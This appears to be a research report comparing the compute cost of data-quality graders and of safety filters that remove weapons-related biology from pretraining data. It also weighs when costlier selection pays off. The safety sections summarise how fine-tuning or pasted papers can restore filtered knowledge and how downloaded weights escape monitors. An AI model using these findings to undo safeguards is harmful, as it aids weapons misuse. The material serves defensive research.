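Essential-Web applied label distillation on a much larger scale than FineWeb-Edu. A 32-billion-parameter model labelled 104.6 million documents, over 200 times as many, and the developers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter classifier on a sample of them. The classifier then labelled 23.6 billion documents in about 90,000 GPU-hours, or about a week on 512 AMD MI300X chips. The corpus keeps all of these documents, with labels for subject, page type, reasoning depth and other properties, so users can choose their own filters.

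At the speeds measured in the paper, the 32-billion-parameter model would have needed about 4.7 million GPU-hours for the same job. Each pass over the sample of 104.6 million documents would take it about 21,000 GPU-hours, and the developers made two passes because they added categories later. They probably labelled far more documents than the classifier needed, since training on 12 billion tokens (about 12 million documents) gave the same agreement as training on 82 billion.

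For FinePDFs, Hugging Face used a newer and larger labeller, Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model with 22 billion active parameters. The team picked it by labelling 10,000 samples with Claude Sonnet 4 and looking for an open model that gave similar scores and ran fast. Qwen3 labelled about 300,000 samples for each of the four prompts, at up to 14 chunks of text per second on each H100. At that peak rate, all four sets of labels would take about 24 H100-hours. A classifier based on ModernBERT-large, which has about 400 million parameters, then graded the documents.

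To save compute on the full run, Hugging Face removed exact duplicates before grading, which cut the English documents from 583 million to 364 million, and graded only the first 2,048 tokens of each document. If the text was longer than 10,000 characters, it also graded the last 2,048 and kept the higher score. It used one classifier to remove spam, about 14% of the English documents, and another to select the top tenth in each language for an educational subset.

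Grading took a small share of this project's compute. A vision model had to read the pages of about 369 million PDFs as images, at roughly five pages per second on an H100. Even at one page per PDF, that would take about 20,000 H100-hours. Running the classifier over the English text would take about 800 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or perhaps a few thousand if utilisation were as low as it often is for small graders.

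In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi extended the DataComp-LM approach to other languages. They filtered web text in 20 languages, using exam questions, instructions and chat conversations as examples of good text. Their best grader combined an existing 279-million-parameter language model with a small trained network, and processed only the first 512 tokens of each document. It kept a tenth of the documents, and the final corpus has about 380 million, so the grader must have processed about 3.8 billion.

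Nvidia's Nemotron-CC combines the scores of several quality classifiers, according to *Essential-Web v1.0*. This reduces the effect of any one classifier's errors, but each additional classifier takes more compute. Hugging Face found that models trained on the educational part of FinePDFs alone outperformed those trained on the second version of Nemotron-CC, so more elaborate grading did not make up for a worse source of text.

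Other developers have gone back to fastText, the cheapest tool. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) and *MiniCPM4* both use it instead of a language-model classifier. Labeling 15 trillion tokens takes about 80,000 CPU-hours with fastText and about 6,000 H100-hours with a language-model classifier. The saving on a single pass is modest, since the H100-hours cost about $16,000 and the CPU-hours also cost money. It matters more to a team that rescores its corpus many times while experimenting, and both papers give faster experiments as a reason for choosing fastText. MiniCPM4's developers also tested which sets of example documents improved a main model before using them to train the classifier.

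### The costs side by side

The table compares the compute used to score each corpus with the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter main model on 1 trillion tokens. That training run takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOPs, or about 29,500 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Figures marked with a dagger are calculated. The rest come from the developers, except the sizes of the FineWeb-Edu and FinePDFs graders, which are those of the open models they are based on. The last column compares GPU-hours where developers reported them and FLOPs elsewhere.

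| Corpus | Grader that read everything | Labels from a large model | Text scored | Share kept | Cost of scoring | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's selection, by Kong and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 2 million | 878 billion tokens | about 25% | 1.8 × 10^21 FLOPs† | 4%† |
| FineWeb-Edu, from *The FineWeb Datasets* | about 110 million | 460,000 | 15 trillion tokens | 9%† | 6,000 H100-hours | 20%† |
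| DataComp-LM's baseline, by Li and colleagues | fastText | none | 33 trillion tokens† | 10% | 175,000 CPU-hours† | under 0.01%† |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | 0.5 billion | 104.6 million | 24 trillion tokens | all, with labels | 90,000 MI300X-hours | 305%† |
| 20-language corpus, by Messmer and colleagues | 279 million | none | up to 1.9 trillion tokens† | 10% | up to 1.1 × 10^21 FLOPs† | up to 3%† |
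| FinePDFs in English, by Hugging Face | about 400 million | about 300,000 per prompt | up to 1.5 trillion tokens† | 86% after spam removal† | up to 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs† | up to 3%† |

The DataComp-LM estimate assumes that fastText runs at the speed given in *Ultra-FineWeb*. FastText's share of FLOPs is tiny because it does almost no arithmetic per word, but 175,000 CPU-hours would still cost thousands of dollars. The FinePDFs row covers one pass by one classifier.

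The percentages based on FLOPs probably underestimate GPU time. Assuming FineWeb-Edu's grader read every token, it used 8% as many FLOPs as the training run but 20% as many GPU-hours. The gap is wider for Essential-Web, at about 60% by FLOPs and 305% by GPU-hours (counting an MI300X-hour as equal to an H100-hour), probably because its classifier writes its 12 labels as text.

The compute used to label Essential-Web seems excessive for training a single 7-billion-parameter model, but its developers expected many users to share the labels. For the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier worked example, FineWeb-Edu's scoring run would take 0.07% as many GPU-hours as training, and Essential-Web's would take about 1%.

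### What each kind of grader can detect

A fastText classifier looks up a list of numbers for each word and short phrase in a document, averages the lists, and applies a linear rule to the result. It can recognise a subject, language or writing style from the vocabulary. It uses almost no information about word order beyond a few adjacent words, so it cannot determine whether a conclusion follows from the argument, or whether a page recommends a procedure or warns against it.

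Vocabulary can be enough to judge a document's general quality. Li and colleagues compared several filters by training 1.4-billion-parameter main models. The models scored 30.2 on the core tasks with fastText, 28.6 when a language model was asked whether each document was useful, 27.2 with a classifier using embeddings, and 27.5 without any of these filters. The fastText result also depended on a careful choice of examples, so it doesn't show that understanding the text is useless. In the multilingual experiments, a transformer-based classifier did better than fastText when both trained on the same examples. Its average rank across benchmarks was 4.4, compared with 7.2 for fastText and 8.7 for no filtering (lower is better).

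Word statistics do much worse at finding a narrow category of text. *Essential-Web v1.0* tests this with pages from websites that people had judged by hand to be mostly about mathematics or programming. The 32-billion-parameter model's subject labels found 98% of the mathematics pages while selecting only 0.5% of the whole sample. A simple fastText classifier had to select 48% of the sample to find as many. It found only 25% of the programming pages, while the large model found 96.5%. The programming test was harsh because the classifier had learned from software documentation and most of the test sites were question-and-answer forums. Choosing training examples as carefully as Li and colleagues did might have narrowed both gaps.

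Small transformer classifiers use the context around each word, and on these subjects they miss almost no relevant pages. On a new sample, the 0.5-billion-parameter Essential-Web classifier found 97.6% of the mathematics pages while selecting 0.52% of documents. Many of these classifiers process only the beginning of a document, and they can apply only the labels they were trained on, so a new question requires new labels and another full pass over the data. They may also learn to recognize the style of good work rather than its substance. A model as small as the Essential-Web classifier is unlikely to be checking the proofs, even though it agrees fairly well with larger models about which pages are technically correct (a kappa of 0.72).

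A large prompted model can answer a new question as soon as someone writes it down, using general knowledge from its training, but its answers are not certain. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest open labeller in the Essential-Web comparison, reached a kappa of 0.92 on a page's broad subject but only 0.60 on its technical correctness. People were not more consistent. When six people labelled 1,150 documents by subject, type, reasoning depth and education level, each of them agreed more with the two large models in the test than with the other people. For labels this loosely defined, a larger model may use more compute without being much more accurate.

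Prompting a large model on every document is also becoming affordable in some cases. At 40% utilisation, FinePDFs' labeller would take about 23,000 H100-hours, or $63,000, to process one full 2,048-token chunk from each of the 364 million English documents. This is nearly as much as training the 7-billion-parameter model in the table. The labeller's peak speed implies only about 7,200 hours, but sustaining that speed on full chunks would require more arithmetic than an H100 can do at 16-bit precision. For the 100-billion-parameter main model, a grader with 22 billion active parameters could process all 26 trillion tokens left after low-compute rule filtering with about 10% of the training FLOPs, plus the compute needed to write its answers.

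## What does it cost to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data?

Because dangerous text is rare and a single missed document may matter, developers set a lower threshold for removing text with a safety filter than with a quality filter. The safety filter therefore also removes a lot of harmless text. Developers lose this training data in addition to using compute to run the filter over the corpus.

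### A word list first, then a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute tried to keep a main model ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They took their examples of such text from WMDP, a public benchmark of questions about hazardous knowledge. Its creators had collected 24,453 papers on the relevant biology, which is close enough to the dangerous kind to stand in for it but fairly harmless to share. The filter has three steps:

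1. Llama 3.3 70B extracted specialist terms from 15,231 of the papers. After dropping terms that are also common in ordinary biology, the researchers had a blocklist of 6,178.
2. A simple program searched every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two went straight into the kept corpus.
3. A classifier with about 400 million parameters read the rest, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. It read long documents in chunks and rejected a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from zero to one.

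The researchers trained the classifier on 198,184 documents. They used a language model to rewrite the dangerous papers as lectures, exams and articles, so that the classifier would not learn to recognise only scientific papers, and added web pages labelled by the 70-billion-parameter model. *Deep Ignorance* itemises the compute for the version that used the classifier throughout training:

| Step | FLOPs | Share of training compute |
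|---|---|---|
| Labelling with the large model | 4.5 × 10^19 | 0.14% |
| Generating synthetic documents | 1.3 × 10^20 | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 6.1 × 10^18 | 0.02% |
| Running it on the main training data | 6.9 × 10^19 | 0.22% |
| Running it on data for the final phase | 7.8 × 10^18 | 0.02% |
| Total | 2.6 × 10^20 | 0.83% |

Preparing the classifier used about 70% of this compute, and that amount need not grow with the corpus. The word search isn't in the table because it runs on ordinary processors.

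The total is below 1% partly because training the main model took more compute than usual. The researchers recomputed some intermediate results to save memory, which raised training compute from the usual 6 FLOPs per parameter per token to 8.32. At 6 FLOPs, filtering would be 1.2% of training compute.

By the 2nR formula, running the classifier on all 500 billion tokens of the main phase would have taken 4 × 10^20 FLOPs, or 1.3% of training compute. The blocklist escalated only 8.42% of documents, but running the classifier on them took about a sixth of the compute needed for the full set, probably because long documents are more likely to contain two listed terms.

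Filtering took about 18% as much GPU time as training, though only 0.83% as many FLOPs. The full filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while training took about 15,600. The GPUs must have been idle for most of the filtering run, perhaps waiting for the word search, so better engineering could remove much of the difference. For the 100-billion-parameter main model from the earlier example, the same pipeline would take about 0.025% of training FLOPs, or a little over 1% of training GPU-hours if it ran no more efficiently.

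### What the filter removed from the model

The main models had 6.9 billion parameters, and each trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were a final phase with more science and instruction data. The researchers tested the models for dangerous knowledge in two ways. The first was a multiple-choice test, without the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. In the second, the model never saw the four options together, and the researchers recorded which one it gave the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

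| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist alone, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the second test, filtering reduced the models' scores to about chance. The differences among the three filters are small, and the apparent gain in general ability comes mostly from one reading comprehension test, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking the filters.

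The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. This was more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can acquire without learning any particular fact.

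### Anthropic's choice of a smaller classifier

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Matching a list of names took the least compute, followed by fastText and then a small fine-tuned classifier, which Chen and colleagues describe only as much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The methods that took the most compute used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a large general model. They either prompted it to judge each document or compared how well two versions of it, one of which had seen dangerous material, predicted the text.

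Sonnet with a prompt had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the small classifier scored 0.94. The team used the small classifier because Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus.

The team also tried having Sonnet check what the small classifier flagged. The compute required should have been manageable, but main models trained on the result showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than models trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that the F1 scores were misleading because they came from documents Claude had written for the test, which differ from real web pages. They also suspect that a prompt can't define harm as finely as labelled examples can. They kept the small classifier on its own.

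At the chosen threshold, filtering reduced the main model's accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which is a modest result for a developer mainly worried about weapons. The team found no significant drop in general knowledge, science, code, prose or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy.

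### Removing tokens instead of documents

If a harmless article contains two dangerous sentences, a document filter has to either keep them or discard the whole article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering only the dangerous tokens. The main model either processes these tokens without learning to predict them, or receives a placeholder instead.

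Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. They measured success by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, placeholders reduced this to about 1/7,000 of the compute actually used, and document filtering reduced it to about 1/30. In a separate comparison at 521 million parameters, token filtering preserved more biology knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge.

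To label single tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They chose one built for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Claude models described its features and picked out the medical ones, and about 600 remained after a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical.

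Rathi and Radford call running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole training corpus prohibitively expensive. That is right for their largest main model, because the pass takes about 1.7 times as much compute as training the main model. For a 100-billion-parameter main model, it would take only 3% of the training compute.

They used label distillation instead, training a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. Whether "virus" refers to medicine or computing can depend on later words in the sentence, so the classifier combines two models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. It reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for the 400-million-parameter model that *Deep Ignorance* used as the basis for its classifier. The difference came partly from pretraining the two small models on educational and medical text.

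Rathi and Radford describe the compute for labelling only as "a small fraction of pretraining compute", but we can estimate the fraction. If each of the two models has 224 million parameters, labelling takes 8.3% of the compute needed to train the 1.8-billion-parameter main model, and pretraining those two models takes another 12%. For the 100-billion-parameter main model, labelling takes 0.15% and the pretraining is negligible.

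Labelling every token takes hardly more compute than labelling every document with the same classifier. A transformer already computes a representation of each token, and turning it into a score takes one small multiplication. But the developer can no longer save compute by truncating documents, because a classifier that stops after 512 tokens can't label the rest.

The training labels can also take less compute to produce. When Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents and each label was applied to every token in them, the resulting filters were only slightly worse.

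### The cost of harmless text

Suppose one document in 10,000 is dangerous and the filter wrongly removes 1% of harmless documents, the same rates as in the earlier conversation-monitoring example. The filter then discards about 100 harmless documents for each dangerous one in the pool. If it misses a tenth of the dangerous documents, it discards about 111 harmless documents for each dangerous one it catches.

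The 100-billion-parameter main model has 20 trillion tokens of training data, or 20 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. Two million of these documents are dangerous, and the filter removes 200 million harmless ones, which contain 200 billion tokens.

One way to value these tokens is by what the developer would have paid to train on them, which is 1% of $23 million, or $230,000. Running a 400-million-parameter classifier over the whole training set takes 0.13% of training compute, or about $31,000 at the same utilisation. On this valuation, losing the text costs over seven times as much as running the classifier.

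This is too pessimistic if the developer has other text to use. Chen and colleagues replaced the removed text with text from a larger pool, and the *Deep Ignorance* team repeated a small part of the corpus. If the replacement text is 90% as useful, the loss falls to $23,000, less than the cost of running the classifier. For a developer that has already used all its good text several times, the loss would be closer to the higher figure.

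The average also doesn't show which subjects lose the most. A filter for biological weapons makes most of its mistakes on biology and medicine, and few on recipes or football reports. If biology made up 2% of the corpus and all the wrongly removed documents came from it, an overall false positive rate of 1% would remove half the biology. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering did the most damage to natural science.

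The classifier's threshold strongly affects how much data is removed. In the final training phase of *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier removed 5.0% of documents at the chosen threshold of 0.0105, and would have removed 2.0% at 0.5. The blocklist alone would have removed 9.4%, so the extra compute for the classifier saved nearly half the text that the blocklist flagged.

Token filtering reduces the loss of harmless text further, because it can remove a 50-token passage and keep the other 950 tokens of the document. It also lets developers compensate for a mediocre classifier. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made an accurate filter much less effective, but that a low threshold for removing tokens could make up for this. A filter with a low threshold removes nearly all the medical text and much of the harmless text, but a sufficiently large main model can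 still learn enough from the remainder. However, their most aggressive settings removed half of all tokens, and performance suffered in every subject.

### Can users simply supply the missing knowledge?

A model trained on filtered data can still read about a pathogen if a user pastes in a paper or gives it a search tool. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could see the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous subjects, made it harder for them to use the abstract. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

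The researchers reply that a person who can give the model a search tool can also use the tool directly, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires finding twenty papers, noticing which ones conflict and working out a procedure. A capable model would help a novice most with that kind of task. The researchers also see an advantage for companies that keep their weights private, because they could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for vetted researchers only.

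Rathi and Radford concede that larger models might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples found by search, so that filtering stops improving with scale. They respond that a model without the background knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, giving a monitor much more text in which to detect the problem. This helps only if the developer is still running the monitor, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

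Fine-tuning can restore knowledge too. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of ESM-2, a family of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. Performance fell on viral proteins but stayed largely the same on others, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on sequences from the missing families restored the lost performance for about $80 in H100 time, even in the largest models, which had 3 billion parameters.

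The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted a similarly small attack, which took 17 hours on two H200 chips. A model may simply relearn protein sequences and written facts at different speeds. For text, the attacker's main expense may be the data. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

### What AI companies do and disclose

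Filtering is now a standard safeguard among the leading developers. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a GovAI survey (Duan et al., August 2026), lists it as one of five current practices, along with post-training techniques, monitoring, access control and evaluations before deployment. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also lists it among common measures in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025).

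The companies say much less about how they filter. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered its open-weight model's training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that the large companies could afford such work but were "incredibly secretive" about it. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, no leading developer had published precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. These details matter most for open-weight models, because some developers have cited filtering as a reason that release is safe, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

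Testing how a filter affects a model is probably the largest expense, because the developer has to train a model on the filtered text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as potentially expensive, error-prone and slow. In *Deep Ignorance*, one training run took 120 times as much compute as building and running the filter. The compute contract for all the project's pretraining runs cost $476,000, about eleven times the cost of renting H100s for a single run at $2.74 an hour.

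## When does a more expensive grader pay for itself in training?

Grading text for quality takes compute, but it can also save compute, because a main model trained on better text reaches a given level of performance sooner. A more compute-intensive grader is worth running only if it saves more compute than it uses.

To check whether a more expensive grader is worth the extra compute, a developer has to count scoring and training against the same budget, since compute spent scoring documents can't be spent on training. Many published comparisons leave out the scoring, so they can favor a grader that picks better data but uses too much compute to be the better plan overall. *When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing models at equal training compute shows which data are better, but that deciding which plan to adopt requires comparing plans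 at equal total compute, including selection.

The compute multiplier is the usual measure of how much better one dataset is than another. If dataset A has a multiplier of 2 over dataset B, a developer training on A needs half the compute to match the performance reached on B. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compares datasets using the best balance between model size and training tokens for each one.

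### The break-even condition

Let C be the compute needed to reach some result on the original data, m the multiplier of the selected data, and r the labelling cost as a share of C. With selection, the developer spends rC on labelling and C/m on training. The total is less than C when

r < 1 − 1/m

With a multiplier m of 1.2, labelling can use up to 16.7% of the original training run's compute without increasing the total, and with a multiplier of 2.1 it can use up to 52.4%. As a share of the shorter run's compute, the limit is m − 1, or 20% and 110%. The first limit also applies when a developer wants a better model from a fixed compute budget. If labelling takes a share r of the budget, the remaining 1 − r is worth m times as much for training, so selection helps when m(1 − r) is greater than 1.

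Rearranging the condition gives the smallest multiplier that justifies a given grader. For the original run, the table uses the 100-billion-parameter main model and its 20 trillion training tokens.

| Grader | Text it reads | Labelling cost (r) | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | raw pool, 200 trillion tokens | 3.3% | 1.03 |
| 22 billion active parameters | after cheap rules, 26 trillion | 9.5% | 1.11 |
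| 70 billion parameters | after cheap rules, 26 trillion | 30% | 1.43 |
| 70 billion parameters | raw pool, 200 trillion | 233% | none is enough |

A grader that costs more than the original run can't pay for itself in a single run, however good its labels are.

These thresholds compare a grader with no grader, so they are too low for most developers, who already have a grader that uses little compute. For them, an upgrade saves compute only if the extra labelling compute, as a fraction of training compute, is less than 1/m for the old grader minus 1/m for the new one. Suppose the 1-billion-parameter grader reads the 26 trillion tokens for 0.4% of training compute and achieves a multiplier of 2. Replacing it with the 70-billion-parameter grader adds about 30%, so the new multiplier would have to be about 5, because the smaller grader has already halved the compute needed for training and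 left much less to save.

Luo and colleagues give a similar condition that uses the share of tokens trained on in place of 1/m. They caution that their condition compares only compute use, so a random subset of the data would also pass. Using m avoids this problem because m compares runs with equal performance, but the developer has to measure it first. Their example of a selector that saves compute overall is D4, which uses embeddings to remove near-duplicates and diversify the remaining data. D4 cut training steps by about 20%, saving about 4,300 GPU-hours, and computing the embeddings took about 888. Its multiplier is therefore 1.25, and labelling used about 4% as much compute as the baseline training run, well below the 20% limit.

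### Yin and Rush's test on fine-tuning

Yin and Rush ran the most systematic test of this trade-off. They use a utility function that scores every document by how much it should help on a target task. The usual approach is to train on the highest-scoring documents, up to a fixed number. Yin and Rush instead limit the total compute used to score the whole pool and train on the chosen subset to a budget K.

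They compared random selection with four utility functions:

- BM25, a formula from search engines, measures word overlap with examples of the target task.
- An embedding model with 220 million parameters measures similarity in meaning to those examples.
- A 7-billion-parameter language model computes each document's perplexity, and the developer keeps documents with high or middling values.
- A gradient method called LESS uses a 7-billion model to estimate how far training on a document would reduce the error on the target examples.

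The pool held 96 million tokens of instructions and answers. Yin and Rush fine-tuned more than 600 models on 2.5% to 100% of it, starting from Llama models with 7, 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and tested them on exam-style knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The next table divides their estimates of selection compute by the compute needed to train each Llama 2 model once on the whole pool.

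| Method | Selection FLOPs | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 10^8 | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Embeddings | 4.4 × 10^16 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 1.53 × 10^18 | 33% | 18% | 3% |
| LESS | 8.27 × 10^18 | 180% | 96% | 17% |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, LESS uses more compute than training on all the data, so it cannot save compute. (Yin and Rush estimated its compute partly from running times. A pure FLOP count gives about 120% of the compute for full training, so the conclusion holds.) In their experiments, BM25 and embeddings performed best for a given total compute budget at 7 and 13 billion parameters, although perplexity came close at 13 billion. Perplexity and LESS beat them only at 70 billion, and only when the developer trained on more than about 5% of the data. LESS consistently performed best when Yin and Rush counted only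 training compute.

To find the crossing points, they fitted a curve to the results:

performance = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) × (1 − e^(−λ × total compute / compute for the full pool))

P₀ is the score before fine-tuning, P_max is the ceiling, and λ is how quickly a method turns compute into performance. Extrapolating the fits from the smaller models, the researchers estimated that perplexity becomes worthwhile when the main model is about five times the size of the grader, and gradients when it is about ten times the size. The 70-billion-parameter runs agree with the second figure, but both ratios depend on how large the pool is, how many times the developer trains on it, and how good the methods that use less compute are.

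For their curve, Yin and Rush also assume that every method reaches the same ceiling after one pass over all the data. This is reasonable for a pool of instructions that people have already curated, but it rules out the main benefit claimed for filtering web text, which is that a model can end up better without the bad documents. They also didn't test trained classifiers, which developers of large corpora mostly use as graders.

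A data selector that uses more compute can be worth it when the fine-tuning job is large enough. Luo and colleagues cite *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, in which the RDS+ method was worth its extra compute over random selection once the selected set reached about 326,000 examples.

### What the pretraining studies counted

*How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2026) tests Ask-LLM, a method the team first described in 2024. Ask-LLM scores a passage by the probability that an existing language model answers "yes" when asked whether the passage would be informative for pretraining. The team trained its main models, which had 800 million parameters, on 524 billion tokens, repeating the selected text as needed. Training on the highest-scoring 60% of C4, a cleaned web corpus of 184 billion tokens, reached the full-data result at least 44% sooner.

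Those comparisons leave out scoring time, which the team reports separately. Training took 24 accelerator-hours, and scoring took 10 with T5-XL, a mid-sized grader. The total with selection is 0.56 × 24 + 10 = 23.44 hours, about 2% less than training without selection. With the largest grader, T5-XXL, scoring took 49 hours, about twice as long as training. "Accelerator-hours" looks like the wrong unit, because no single chip could do that much training in 24 hours. The figures are probably hours on a large group of chips, and the comparison holds if both jobs used the same group.

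Ask-LLM's extra compute is easier to justify where lower-compute graders fail. A 797-million-parameter main model trained on the 10% of C4 chosen by a 7-billion-parameter Ask-LLM grader performed like a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on all of C4. When a lower-compute quality classifier chose the 10%, the main model performed no better than one of the same size trained on all of C4. When 60% or more of the data was kept, lower-compute methods came close to Ask-LLM. Larger graders also became more useful as the main model grew, which is the best evidence here that some developers should use more than the minimum compute for grading.

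*MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) includes the compute used for selection in its totals. Its method updates the grader during training, because the documents that help a model early on differ from those that help it later. Every 10,000 steps, the main model trains for one step on each document in a small sample, and the researchers measure how its error on a reference task changes. A small classifier learns to predict this change and scores the rest of the corpus. Selection took 11.5% of total FLOPs for a 1-billion-parameter main model and 21.7% for a 410-million-parameter one. The larger model matched the performance it reached with randomly selected documents while using 43.3% of the FLOPs, including those for selection.

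That saving rests on a small difference in scores. At the end of training, the 1-billion-parameter model averaged 47.5% with MATES and 46.4% with random data, with listed standard errors of about 1.4 points. Where a learning curve is nearly flat, a one-point difference translates into a large saving in compute, even if the difference is noise. The same experiments give little reason to use a bigger grader. QuRating, which scores documents with a larger language model, more than doubled the total FLOPs and averaged 46.9%.

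FLOP counts also understate how much GPU time MATES needs. *DAiSy* reports that tuning and running MATES's grader took 37.0 of 66.5 GPU-hours, so the whole run used 2.3 times as many GPU-hours as plain training. A developer who pays for GPU time would therefore need a multiplier of about 2.3 to break even in one run, instead of the 1.13 that the FLOP count implies for the 1-billion model. DAiSy's own method never runs the main model on documents it doesn't select, so it adds about 5.6% to training FLOPs and would need a multiplier of 1.06 to break even.

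*CoLoR-Filter* (Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mainly reports savings in data, not compute. The researchers trained a 150-million-parameter model on general web text, then fine-tuned a copy on examples of the target. A document scores well if the copy predicts it better than the original does. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on documents chosen this way did as well as one trained on 25 billion randomly chosen tokens, using 25 times less data when the target was books and 11 times less when it was a set of eight question-answering tests.

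To count the compute, Brandfonbrener and colleagues use one token read by the small model as their unit:

total = 3p + 2τn + 3nL

Here p is the number of tokens used to train the first small model, n the number selected, τ the number of candidates per selected token, and L the main model's compute relative to the small one's, about 5.5. The middle term has a 2 because both small models read every candidate. With 16 candidates per selected token, the total for books is 82 billion units, compared with 412.5 billion for random data, a fivefold reduction. For the question-answering tests, the total is 154.8 billion, about a 2.7-fold reduction.

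The most selective setting, with 64 candidates per token, produced the headline figures and uses the least training data, but it saves less compute. By the same formula, its total is about 154 billion units for books and 338 billion for the tests, so an 11-fold saving in data becomes only a 1.2-fold saving in compute.

### A multiplier of 2.1 from a cheap grader

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). The researchers embed 10 million web documents alongside training examples from standard benchmarks and rank the documents by similarity to those examples. They then train a fastText classifier to recognise the top tenth and use it to score the full pool. Across more than 500 models, BETR achieved an average compute multiplier of 2.1 over DataComp-LM's baseline filter and 4.7 over unfiltered data.

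These multipliers count only training compute, but leaving out the compute used for filtering matters little here. If the documents average 1,000 tokens and the embedding model has about half a billion parameters, embedding them takes around 10^19 FLOPs, as much as the smallest training runs in the study but only 0.1% of a 10^22-FLOP run. DataComp-LM's filter also runs fastText over everything, so the upgrade adds little other compute.

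BETR's gain came from a better definition of good text, and the grader that read the pool was no larger. When the researchers replaced fastText with language-model classifiers of 85 and 302 million parameters, these predicted the rankings more accurately, but the main models trained on the text they selected scored 61.8 and 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 with fastText. The researchers have no explanation for this. The result suggests that developers who want better quality scores try new labels before a bigger classifier.

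The multiplier depends heavily on the test. Compared with no filtering, BETR's multiplier on one of the two corpora was 10.4 for easy science questions and 1.8 for a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. On 39 varied benchmarks that the filter had not targeted, the resulting model scored 44.2, below the DataComp-LM baseline's 46.3. The figure of 2.1 is therefore optimistic for a developer who wants general ability. When the filter targeted those 39 benchmarks instead, the model at least matched the baseline on the original ten.

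The next table compares the single-run results using the same measures. The multiplier and labelling compute for MATES are based on the assumption that selection took a constant share of compute throughout the run. The CoLoR-Filter rows use 16 candidates per token.

| Method and comparison | Multiplier before selection cost | Labelling cost (r) | Net multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-LLM with T5-XL, against all of C4 | 1.8 | 42% | 1.02 |
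| MATES, 1-billion main model, against random data | 2.6 | 5% | 2.3 |
| CoLoR-Filter for books, against random data | 17 | 14% | 5.0 |
| CoLoR-Filter for eight tests, against random data | 8.3 | 26% | 2.7 |
| BETR, against DataComp-LM's filter | 2.1 | about 0.1% at 10^22 FLOPs | 2.1 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because their targets and baselines differ. Matching a narrow target such as books is easier than improving a model in general, and random web text is a weaker baseline than the output of a good filter.

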